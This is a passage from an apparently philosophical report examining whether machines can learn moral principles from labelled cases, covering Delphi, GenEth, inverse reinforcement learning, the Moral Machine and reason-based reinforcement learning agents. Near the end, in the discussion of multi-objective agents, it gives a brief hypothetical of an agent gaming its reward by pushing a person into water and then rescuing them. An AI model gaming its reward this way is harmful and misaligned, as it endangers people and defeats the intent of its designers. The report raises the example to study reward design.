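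The length of a rule of this kind does not by itself decide whether it is a principle. Few people think that a law of nature has to be short enough for us to understand. A table of 1,024 verdicts is short enough to read in an afternoon, but it is still a list. A formula with millions of terms might give correct verdicts in an unlimited number of cases that were not used to find it. That seems to be enough for the formula to count as a summary, and if it also helped to explain the verdicts, it would be a law.

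Such a formula would refute particularists who hold that morality has no finite, exceptionless principles, but not those who claim only, as Dancy later did, that moral thought can do without principles. Nobody could memorize the formula, cite it to Ben as the reason he deserves an apology, or find a mistake in it by reading it. To find out whether it gives any weight to the day of the week, we would have to change the day in many cases and see whether the verdicts changed.

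## What training data can and cannot settle

Every verdict in Guarini's experiments came from Guarini. Later developers have replaced the single philosopher with thousands of people, who read short descriptions of situations and say whether somebody acted wrongly. The developers then train a model to predict these answers, or *labels*, from the descriptions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write down a typical quantity that training tries to make small:

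−Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is the nth description, jₙ is the label somebody gave it, and p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigns to that label. With natural logarithms, a case adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the actual label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. The formula has terms for descriptions and labels but none for moral facts, so a model with a low sum has learned which verdicts people give.

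Suppose that a model correctly predicts what people would say if Dora broke her promise. "Most people would judge that Dora acted wrongly" is a non-normative fact, since an anthropologist could report it without taking any view on promises. To conclude that Dora would act wrongly, we need another premise:

> Most people would judge that Dora acted wrongly.
> If most people would judge that an act is wrong, it is wrong.
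> Therefore Dora acted wrongly.

The second line is a bridge principle about judgments instead of promises. Hardly anyone will accept it if it means that people's judgments *make* acts wrong, because slavery was wrong even where most people approved of it. It is more plausible if "usually" is added and it means that judgments are a *sign* of wrongness, since something else, such as the broken promise, could make the act wrong.

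### Principles from philosophy, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object that learning ethics from data alone ignores the gap between "is" and "ought". "Many people find deception to be unethical" is a non-normative premise, so it cannot establish by itself that deception is unethical. They illustrate the danger with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft ended the experiment.

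A developer could close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. Kim and colleagues grant that this works but ask what justifies the premise. An earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), calls such a premise unacceptable on its face, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

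Choosing better examples doesn't remove the need for a principle. The 2019 version describes a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. If it had observed pedestrians on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. Anyone who picks well-behaved pedestrians for it to copy is already applying a standard of good behaviour.

This objection limits what we may infer from a trained model, but it does not show that the model's verdicts are false. A network could give the right verdict on nearly every act even if nobody had justified the step from its labels to moral facts. Anyone who treats its output as a moral verdict needs the extra premise linking the two.

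Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid system in which people supply ethical principles, justified by philosophical argument, and machine learning supplies the facts the principles apply to. Their three principles concern generalization, utility and respect for autonomy. Under the generalization principle, I may act on certain reasons only if I can rationally believe that everyone with those reasons could act the same way while my reasons still applied.

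In one of their examples, I see watches on open display in a shop and steal one, because I would like a watch and can get away with taking it. Let C(x) mean that x has these two reasons, and let A(x) mean that x steals. The principle yields a *test proposition*, which has to be true if the theft is to be ethical:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here *a* is the thief, P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe it. The double arrow means that x regards C as justifying A. The theft passes the test only if the thief can rationally believe that everybody could steal for these reasons while she still got away with it. But if everybody did, shops would install security measures, and she would no longer get away with it. The test proposition is false, so the theft is unethical. A machine could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread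 theft and use their answers as evidence, without asking anyone whether stealing is wrong.

The same test rules out using an ambulance's siren whenever it would make the trip faster. If every ambulance used its siren on every trip, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens.

People's moral opinions still matter in this system, but only as facts to which the principles apply. Where drivers consider it wrong to pull out without waiting for a gap in the traffic, nobody expects a car to do so. Pulling out may therefore cause an accident, so the utility principle forbids it.

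The hybrid system makes its bridge principles explicit, which makes them easier to dispute but doesn't establish them. Kim and colleagues say they are not trying to defend the ones they chose. It is also doubtful that data alone can show whether a test proposition is true, because "can rationally believe" may itself be a normative notion. The test also depends on the agent's reasons. A thief who steals only on Saturdays when the shop is short of staff has a narrower plan, which might pass. Kim and colleagues answer that a plan should contain the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act, but someone still has to find out which conditions those are.

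### Judgments as evidence

A developer who trains a model on labels can defend the weaker premise that judgments are usually a sign of what is right and wrong by pointing out that scientists also rely on what observers report. Ross thought that ethics has to start from what educated people believe after careful thought, much as a natural science starts from what people perceive. Kim and colleagues (2019) quote this comparison and reject it. They argue that to find out whether experts' convictions are usually right, we would first have to identify the valid principles in some other way, and then we might as well start from those principles. They also cite experiments in which irrelevant details influence moral intuitions, and point out that professional ethicists do little better than anyone else.

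If the first argument worked, it would also count against trusting our senses, because we cannot confirm that they are reliable without using them. Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that an infant who refused to trust her perception and memory until she had evidence of their reliability would never learn anything, because all her evidence would come through them. She has to trust them provisionally and adjust when her expectations fail.

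Railton thinks people become sensitive to ethically relevant features through experience, much as they learn about causes and other people's minds, though he does not compare labels with scientific observations. Three- and four-year-olds in various cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. This suggests that children do more than repeat the verdicts they hear, and that labels could therefore carry information about something besides local opinion.

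Still, evidence that people reliably notice harm is not evidence that harm makes acts wrong. It is also less clear how we would discover moral mistakes than scientific ones. A physicist with a false theory eventually gets readings she didn't expect, but a community that approves of slavery may predict everything that happens to it and never have to revise its moral views, unless we count the protests of the enslaved as evidence against those views.

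What we can learn from the labels depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose 101 people judge an act independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because they all grew up with the same prejudice, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. In both cases, we would typically see about 60 people on one side and 40 on the other. Asking more people makes the majority more predictable, but it doesn't tell us which case we are in.

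Talat and colleagues think the comparison with observation is confused, and they call it a category error to treat morality as a question like the weight of an ox. When many people once guessed an ox's weight, the average guess was very close to the truth, but anyone can check that weight on a scale. Moral views change through debate and dissent, as they did when slavery was abolished, and an average of current opinion cannot replace this process.

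The lack of a scale is a real difference, but it doesn't show that there is nothing for people to get right. Talat and colleagues themselves say that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even in parts of Europe where most people hold anti-Roma views. If a majority can be mistaken about this, then judgments can be more or less accurate, though it is difficult to establish how accurate they are.

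### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues applied this kind of learning on a large scale in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Their system, Delphi, predicts people's moral judgments about everyday situations described in a phrase or a sentence. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), gives the results.

Delphi's training data was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million came from an older dataset, Social Chemistry, and the rest came from three other datasets. The people who made the judgments were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. According to Talat and colleagues, many of the situations they judged came from Reddit, particularly a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

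Delphi's answers matched the labels 92.8 per cent of the time on situations kept out of its training data. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with them, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. Those GPT models are now old, so the figures show little about how Delphi would compare with current models.

Delphi's verdicts also depend on context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations with contexts of varying complexity. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's verdicts, and in 74.5 per cent of cases the size of the change also matched. Delphi has therefore learned general patterns in how its annotators judge, not just a list of their verdicts.

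The 92.8 per cent measures Delphi's agreement with the labels, not its moral accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that every verdict is either "wrong" or "not wrong" and that 5 per cent of the labels are false. Delphi would be correct in 87.8 per cent of cases if it reproduced all the false labels, and in 97.8 per cent if it disagreed with all of them. A model that matched every label would be correct in 95 per cent of cases, so it could be morally less accurate than a model that scored lower on the test.

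A label may not express a moral judgment. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi rates drinking soy milk as "bad" for someone allergic to soy, which is true but not a moral criticism. When the labels mix advice about health, manners, religion and morality, a model can predict them well without distinguishing what is wrong from what is merely unwise.

Talat and colleagues' main criticism is that Delphi presents surveyed opinion as a moral verdict. They argue that such a model can at best imitate the population that supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. A survey would report that a certain share of these people consider an act wrong, but Delphi answers that the act is wrong. The critics consider any system that gives such answers normative, whatever its developers intend. They add that conflicting judgments are a strength in a description of public opinion, but that moral verdicts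 ought to be consistent.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. They designed it to predict judgments, not to prescribe a "moral truth", and they released the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' views without necessarily endorsing them. They also think that learning from many people reduces the influence of the researchers' own values.

Jiang and colleagues take their framework from the American philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 suggested looking for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases. Rawls later argued that we must also use principles to correct judgments, so that ethics works "from both ends". Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the part that starts from judgments.

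This reply correctly describes what Delphi learned, and an answer such as "most of our annotators would call this wrong" would avoid implying more. But the researchers evaluate Delphi as more than a description of its annotators' judgments. In one test, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social and demographic identities to form statements, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, most often those about people with low socioeconomic status or from regions of conflict. When the statements said that people *should* have the rights, it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent.

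The researchers counted every disagreement as evidence of bias, on the stated assumption that everyone should have all these rights. That assumption is reasonable, but it is normative. If the annotators had been prejudiced against homeless people, Delphi could have failed the test by predicting their judgments correctly.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting Delphi. They collected more judgments on public queries that it had answered badly, many of them about social justice, which reduced the two error rates to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. They also built a version that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing, to find the most consistent overall verdict. This version is meant for queries such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Both corrections depend on normative choices by the researchers, the second in much the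 way that Kim and colleagues recommend. However, the second still relies partly on Delphi's learned moral verdicts, whereas the hybrid system that Kim and colleagues recommend would use learning only to establish facts.

### Features that always occur together

Even if we assume that all the labels are correct, they may fit several principles. Here are four cases:

| Case | Breaks a promise? | Leaves somebody worse off? | Label |
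|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays in bed, and Ben has to pay for a taxi | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Dora keeps a bicycle that she promised to return, and its owner has to walk | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Carl drives Ben to the station, as he promised | No | No | Not wrong |
| Eva spends a free morning reading | No | No | Not wrong |

If every act labelled wrong in the training data both breaks a promise and leaves somebody worse off, and every other act does neither, the labels cannot show which feature matters. Four rules fit the data. An act could be wrong if it breaks a promise, if it leaves somebody worse off, if it does both, or if it does at least one of the two. More cases like these would not rule out any of the four, so which rule a learner adopts would depend on its inductive bias.

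To separate the first two rules, we need a case with only one feature. Frank promised his dying uncle to visit his grave every spring. This year he doesn't go. Nobody else knows about the promise, and nobody is worse off. A second case separates the remaining rules. Grace takes the last seat on a train, so a stranger has to wait an hour for the next one, but she has promised nobody anything.

| An act is wrong if it … | Frank | Grace |
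|---|---|---|
| breaks a promise | Wrong | Not wrong |
| leaves somebody worse off | Not wrong | Wrong |
| does both | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| does at least one of the two | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule gives a different pair of verdicts, so correct labels for Frank and Grace would rule out all but one rule. But people disagree about Frank. Followers of Ross will say his act is pro tanto wrong, and many utilitarians will say it isn't. Defenders of rival principles often disagree about the cases that separate those principles, so the labels a learner most needs may be the least reliable.

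Ordinary situations also seldom separate the features neatly. One result from Delphi suggests that more varied descriptions help. Jiang and colleagues compared training on simple descriptions, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included fuller ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Accuracy was 87.1 per cent with the simple descriptions and 89.7 per cent with the mixture, although the mixture was seven times smaller. They measured grammatical complexity, not moral complexity, but the fuller descriptions may have helped by separating features that simple ones leave together.

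Philosophers deliberately construct separating cases. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. Railton regularly polls his students on different versions. About 80 per cent say one should divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. About 75 per cent say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. People may object to using somebody as a means or to killing somebody with their own muscular force, and either explanation fits both results.

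Further cases count against both explanations. In "Loop", the side track leads back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the worker there. He is used as a means, yet about 80 per cent say that one should divert the trolley. In "Beckon", one can save the five by beckoning to a man who can't see the trolley, so that he steps in front of it. This involves no force against him, yet 60 to 70 per cent say that one should not do it. The use of a gesture doesn't explain their disapproval, since 70 to 90 per cent approve in "Wave", where a wave gets the five workers off the track but also leads another worker onto it.

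Railton polled his students and found that their trust follows the same division, though he warns that the polls were informal. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for diverting the trolley or waving. He suggests that the students are partly judging what kind of person would perform the act, and that these judgments may be "tracking something real" about people's characters. Even if he is right about what guides his students, it may not be what makes pushing the man wrong.

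### From behaviour to preferences

Some methods try to learn what people value from their actions rather than their verdicts. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes a person's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is harder than it looks when people make mistakes.

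They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns her preferences into actions and includes all her biases and weaknesses. Together they produce her *policy* π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

We can observe only the policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. So no behaviour rules out any preferences. It is like knowing that two numbers add up to 12 and having to say what the first one is.

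Suppose that Ann keeps her promises on most Saturdays but sometimes stays in bed. We would probably say that she wants to keep them and is occasionally weak-willed. But other descriptions fit equally well:

- She wants exactly what she does on each occasion, and always succeeds in getting it.
- She wants nothing, and simply behaves in this way.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses what is worst by her own standards.

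Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits their data, so one might hope that simplicity excludes these strange descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, and argue as follows:

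1. Any pair that fits Ann's behaviour can be used to compute her policy in a few extra steps. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each strange description can be constructed from the policy in a few steps. For the first one, we give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.
3. So the strange descriptions are among the simplest that fit.

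Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also changes the complexity very little. If the sensible description of Ann is fairly simple, so is one that gives her exactly the opposite preferences.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description is extremely short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible description is more complex than the strange ones. They point out that the sensible description would have to specify the exact strength of each human bias, and that people disagree about what is rational.

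They regard their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". To find out what somebody wants, a program needs *normative assumptions*, for example about what counts as a mistake, and it can't derive these from observations. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about each other's preferences.

With such an assumption, behaviour can reveal a lot about what people value. One common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Carl drives Ben nine times out of ten and otherwise stays at home, then driving Ben is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than staying at home. We still can't tell what either option is worth on its own, but adding the same constant to both values wouldn't change his preferences. If we assumed instead that Carl tends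 to choose what he values less, the same behaviour would imply that driving Ben is worth about 2.2 less to him than staying at home.

Noisy rationality is often too strong an assumption, because people also make systematic mistakes. Other researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred these biases together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a promising approach, then under review, that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to people who are systematically irrational. These methods make preferences easier to identify by adding assumptions, so they do not contradict the original result.

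Moral labels, like the choices used to infer preferences, are behaviour, and they can reflect people's errors as well as their moral views. If people judge attractive wrongdoers more leniently, they may think that good looks matter morally, or they may be making a mistake by their own standards. The labels would be the same in either case, so a developer who corrects them for bias has to assume which patterns express people's moral views and which are errors.

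### Verdicts on every possible case

Suppose now that we had correct verdicts on every possible act, including acts nobody will ever perform. The following argument is this report's own inference from the difference between intensional principles and hyperintensional ones, which also specify what makes acts right or wrong.

If the utilitarian God of the earlier examples supplies the labels, then "an act is wrong because it fails to maximize happiness" and "an act is wrong because God condemns it" both fit the labels in every case. Any measure of success that depends only on verdicts, including the formula at the start of this section, must therefore give them the same score. Under the second principle, God's labels make acts wrong, so even an infallible labeller's verdicts alone could not show whether he reports moral facts or creates them.

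Choosing the simpler of the two principles would reflect a preference of the learner's that the verdicts don't support, and it would need a reason to think that simpler principles are more likely to name the true grounds. For many practical purposes the choice doesn't matter, because a machine that followed either principle would act in the same way. It does matter if we want the machine to explain its verdicts, or if we want to know whether it has learned a moral law.

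Verdicts can therefore provide evidence for the first three marks of a law-like principle, but not for the fourth, which is that it identifies what makes acts wrong.

Labels that include reasons would provide more information. If people labelled Ann's act "wrong, because she broke a promise", a model could learn to predict the reasons as well as the verdicts. The two principles about happiness and God would then fit different labels, since each implies a different reason.

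But such labels would also be people's judgments, now about what makes acts wrong, and we would need another bridge principle to get from the grounds people cite to the real grounds. People also may not know why they judge as they do. Railton notes that a moral intuition can feel compelling even when we have little insight into how we arrived at it and can't give a satisfactory rationale. Someone who has to write down a reason may give one that sounds right but had no effect on her verdict.

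The reasons people ordinarily give are also too brief to answer some of the philosophers' questions. "Because she promised" leaves open whether the full ground is that Ann promised or that she *freely* promised. We could ask people to choose between the two, but many would have no settled view. The label also wouldn't show whether the principle about promises is a law or a summary, since Berker and his opponents could both accept the label.

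## Methods that learn stated principles from cases

A trained network may follow a rule that nobody can read, but researchers have also built several kinds of program that take cases with verdicts and return a readable rule, written as a sentence or a short formula.

How much of a bridge principle such a program learns depends on how people describe the cases to it. If the descriptions mention only promises, taxis and injuries, the program has to learn the whole connection between these facts and the verdicts, but if they mention "harm" or "a violated duty", their writers have already supplied part of that connection.

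### Rules about conflicting duties

Ross left conflicts between duties to judgment. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have used experts' verdicts to learn principles for settling such conflicts. With Chris Armen, they built MedEthEx, a program for a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three prima facie duties. The three researchers report that the program needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest.

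*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program. An ethicist gives the program a dilemma with two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features, scores each action on each feature with a whole number, and states which action is preferable. In the main example, a car's automatic system can take control or leave the driver in control. Each number below is the preferable action's score on a feature minus the other action's score.

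| Case | Better action | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes lanes to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
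| 5. Driver speeds greatly without an excuse | Take | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth uses *inductive logic programming* to search for a logical rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. Each case is a positive example, and swapping its two actions produces a negative one. The program starts with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum scores that the rule requires until no negative example meets them. If a positive example no longer meets them, the program adds an alternative clause for that example and repeats the process.

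After the first four cases, the rule has three clauses. In plain terms, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better at avoiding a collision.
- It is at most 1 point worse at staying in lane, at most 1 point worse at respecting the driver's autonomy, and at most 3 points worse at preventing harm.

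Unlike a list, this rule also applies to cases 5 and 6, but when we work out its verdicts, both are wrong. In case 6, taking control meets none of the conditions, because it is no better on lanes or collisions and 2 points worse on autonomy. Leaving the driver in control meets the last condition, because it is only 2 points worse at preventing harm. Under the rule, the driver therefore stays in control and hits the person. The Andersons call such verdicts on untested cases provisional, and the program would revise its rule if an ethicist entered cases 5 and 6.

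The Andersons also tested principles that GenEth had learned in several domains. Ethicists agreed with the system's judgment on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent.

GenEth relies on something like supervenience. If an ethicist gives different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects a contradiction, and she has to add a feature or use a finer scale. This is a useful check on her consistency, but an extra feature can remove almost any contradiction, so she still has to judge whether the new feature matters.

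The ethicist also supplies most of the bridge from the situation on the road to the duties. "Staying in lane" is a non-normative description, but "respect for driver autonomy" is normative, and someone has to decide how many points of harm prevention are at stake when a vehicle is following closely. GenEth infers from the verdicts whether there is a duty to increase or to reduce each feature, and it learns which duties prevail when they conflict.

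### A bias towards narrow rules

GenEth starts with the most general rule and narrows it only as far as the cases require. A Bayesian learner can instead favor narrower rules. It gives each candidate rule a probability before seeing the examples, then multiplies it by the probability that the rule would have produced them.

Suppose that an adult gives a child five examples of wrong acts. The child is considering two rules. The broad rule forbids eight types of act, all of which break a promise. The narrow rule forbids only the four types that also leave somebody worse off. All five examples fall within these four types. If the adult picks each example at random from the forbidden types, the probabilities are:

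Narrow rule: (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

Broad rule: (1/8)⁵ = 1/32,768

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32, to 1. This inference follows the *size principle*, which Nichols and colleagues have used to model how people learn moral rules. Both rules are consistent with all the examples, but five in a row without a harmless broken promise would be a surprising coincidence if the broad rule were true. If the child had initially thought the broad rule ten times as likely, she should now think the narrow one 3.2 times as likely. A single example of a harmless broken promise, like Frank's unvisited grave, would eliminate the narrow rule.

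The inference depends on how the adult picks the examples. If he comments on whatever the child sees, the examples may include no harmless broken promises only because she has not seen any. Both rules then predict his five verdicts equally well, so the examples favour neither. A developer who collects moral judgments from an internet forum has a similar problem, because people post the cases that bother them rather than a random sample of wrong acts.

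The size principle also favours rules with irrelevant details. A rule that forbids breaking promises only on Saturdays covers a seventh as many cases as one that forbids it all week. If all five examples happened on a Saturday, they would favour the Saturday rule by 7⁵, or 16,807, to 1. A sensible learner avoids this conclusion by giving such rules an extremely low probability from the start. This means assuming in advance that days do not matter, which she cannot have learned from the examples. Whoever writes down the candidate rules also decides what counts as one type of act, and the numbers four and eight depend on that decision.

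### Using a neural network to correct a formula

In the *Moral Machine*, an online game, players chose which of two groups a driverless car would kill. The game collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked for a readable formula that predicts these choices. Their larger follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), analyzed 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

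Their formula gives each group a value:

v = Σᵢ uᵢlᵢ + Σₘ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and uᵢ is the value of one such character. Each fₘ is 1 if a certain principle applies to the group and 0 if not, and λₘ is the strength of that principle. The probability that a player saves the group on the left is

e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

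so if the left group is worth 1 more than the right, about 73 per cent of players should save it. The first version of the formula had 20 character values and two principles. One counted against saving a group if the car had to swerve to do so, and the other counted against people who were crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information.

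The network was slightly more accurate, so the formula had to be missing something. One might look for what it missed in the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the players' choices. But if y is the observed share of players who save a group, f the true tendency, g the formula's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise, then on average

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

With millions of different dilemmas, the largest discrepancies mostly come from noise. In the worst case, 99.4 per cent of 649 players apparently killed four humans to save a dog and three cats. Only 11.3 to 25.5 per cent made a similar choice in 44 similar dilemmas, which suggests that the data for this one were misleading. The network, which had learned from all the dilemmas together, predicted 16.8 per cent for this dilemma.

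Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with the network instead of with the raw data. In the first study, they found a dilemma in which the car could save either a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally or a cat that was crossing legally. The network predicted that 79.7 per cent of players would save the woman, and 77.9 per cent did. The formula predicted 41.1 per cent, because the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between a woman and a cat. They corrected the formula by adding a principle that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals.

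They repeated the process until the formula and the network were about equally accurate:

| Model | Accuracy on new decisions |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Character values and two principles | 75.6% |
| Plus six contrasts, such as old versus young | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts, such as doctors versus others | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
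| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

A table that recorded how players had divided on each dilemma reached 80.4 per cent, but the researchers tested it on the same decisions they had used to compile it. Because the table is only a list, the figure does not measure how well it would do on a new dilemma.

The formula gained only 1.2 percentage points after the first version, but the additions revealed unexpected patterns. The preference for humans over animals was weaker when the humans were criminals. In a separate experiment, participants who had to choose between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other humans.

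Another pattern shows that players did not just add up values. If they had, adding an adult woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman would have made no difference. It made little difference when the girl was crossing legally. When she was crossing illegally, however, players penalized her side more if it included the adult, perhaps because they excused a child who was on her own. In a follow-up experiment, three of the four differences that the researchers expected were statistically significant, as was one of eight that they did not expect.

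Here the inputs were mostly non-normative, although "criminal" and "crossing illegally" refer to the law. The Moral Machine's designers chose the characters and crossing signals and built the six contrasts into the game. When Agrawal and colleagues added these contrasts to the network's inputs, it learned faster but did no better once it had enough data. So the network had found general patterns without being given the contrasts, and people could then state those patterns in a readable formula. But this evidence comes from a game with 20 kinds of character, and most moral situations are harder to describe in 42 numbers.

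The formula predicts players' choices and is not a list of moral truths. For example, when there was no crossing signal, players treated people they valued less, such as large people, almost as if those people were crossing illegally. A readable model at least lets us notice this pattern and reject it.

### Learning how much reasons weigh

Later researchers have tried to learn the weights of reasons without assuming that each reason has the same weight in every situation. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) represents a situation as a diagram of reasons and the disablers, attenuators and intensifiers that affect them.

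In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece would like it. The promise and your own pleasure each give you a reason of weight 2 to eat it. Your niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her. On the simplest formula, eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2. Suppose your mother then releases you from the promise and your niece regrets the theft. The release disables the reason from the promise, and the regret reduces the reason from the theft to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4, so you ought to give it to her.

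Alcaraz and colleagues assume somebody has already drawn the diagram and use a *genetic algorithm* to find the weights. The algorithm starts with ten sets of weights and counts how many training cases each set classifies correctly. It keeps the better sets, combines parts of them, changes some weights at random, and repeats this a hundred times. With 200 training cases, it classified about 90 per cent of new cases correctly when there were 50 reasons and modifiers, and more than 80 per cent when there were 100.

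The researchers generated the cases from diagrams with known weights. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can recover enough of a known pattern to predict new verdicts, but not that human moral verdicts follow such a pattern.

The researchers also tried four formulas for how modifiers change the weight of a reason, and fitted each one to cases generated with the others. The results were almost as good as with the formula that had generated the cases, and the additive formula did better on the others' cases (94.5 to 95.4 per cent) than on its own (90.3 per cent). High accuracy therefore does not establish that a program has found how reasons interact. The program also receives each fact already marked as a reason for or against an act, or as something that affects a reason, so it learns only how much these considerations count.

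### Agents that learn default rules from criticism

Baum and colleagues want agents to learn default rules like Horty's while they act. In their test scenario, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge on a simple map. People wander about, and some fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into somebody on the bridge, it pushes that person into the water.

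The robot learns to make deliveries by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. It learns its moral rules separately, from a *moral judge* who tells the robot after a mistake what it should have done and why. If the robot walks past a drowning woman, for example, the judge objects that it should have rescued her because she was in the water, and the robot adds the rule "if a person is in the water, rescue them". In the same way, it can learn to wait if somebody is on the bridge.

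These rules conflict when the only way to reach a drowning person is across an occupied bridge. Without a ranking, there are two proper scenarios, and the robot picks one at random. After further feedback, it can learn to rank rescuing above waiting. The rules then act as a filter, or *shield*, that removes every action that does not fit the robot's obligations before the robot chooses.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a first working version and compares it with a *multi-objective* agent, which has no explicit rules and receives separate rewards for deliveries and for moral behaviour. Such rewards are difficult to design. For example, if a rescue earned 10 points and pushing somebody off the bridge lost 6, an agent could gain 4 points by pushing a person in and pulling them out again. A rule against pushing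 people would prevent this, unless something outranked it.

Dargasz also discusses *overfitting*, in which an agent learns a priority that depends on accidental details of its training environment. Dargasz regards better generalization as a conceptual advantage of reason-based agents. Once the robot has learned to put rescues first, it can apply this ranking on any map where the same morally relevant facts hold, wherever the bridge is, because the rules do not refer to its position.

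This advantage comes partly from how the researchers describe the map. They label each situation with its morally relevant facts, such as that a person is on the bridge or in the water, so the robot does not have to work out which details matter. The labels can also leave out something important. With only these two labels, the robot cannot distinguish one person on the bridge from three, so it must give the same verdict in both cases.

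"A person is in the water" is a non-normative fact, so in this respect the method starts from less normative input than GenEth does. But the judge's feedback includes both the verdict and the reason for it, which are the two halves of the bridge principle. The robot has little left to infer except the ranking and the movements that a rescue requires. The judge in Dargasz's experiments was a program with rules, so agreement with it cannot show that the rules are correct. Dargasz suggests that pushing somebody off the bridge to rescue another person is arguably morally justifiable. Most of Railton's students might disagree, since they would not push a man off a footbridge to save five people.

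### Norms from precedents

According to *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit take the common law as their model. Its judges decide one case at a time, and each decision restricts what later judges may decide. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) proposes applying this approach to a robot childminder.

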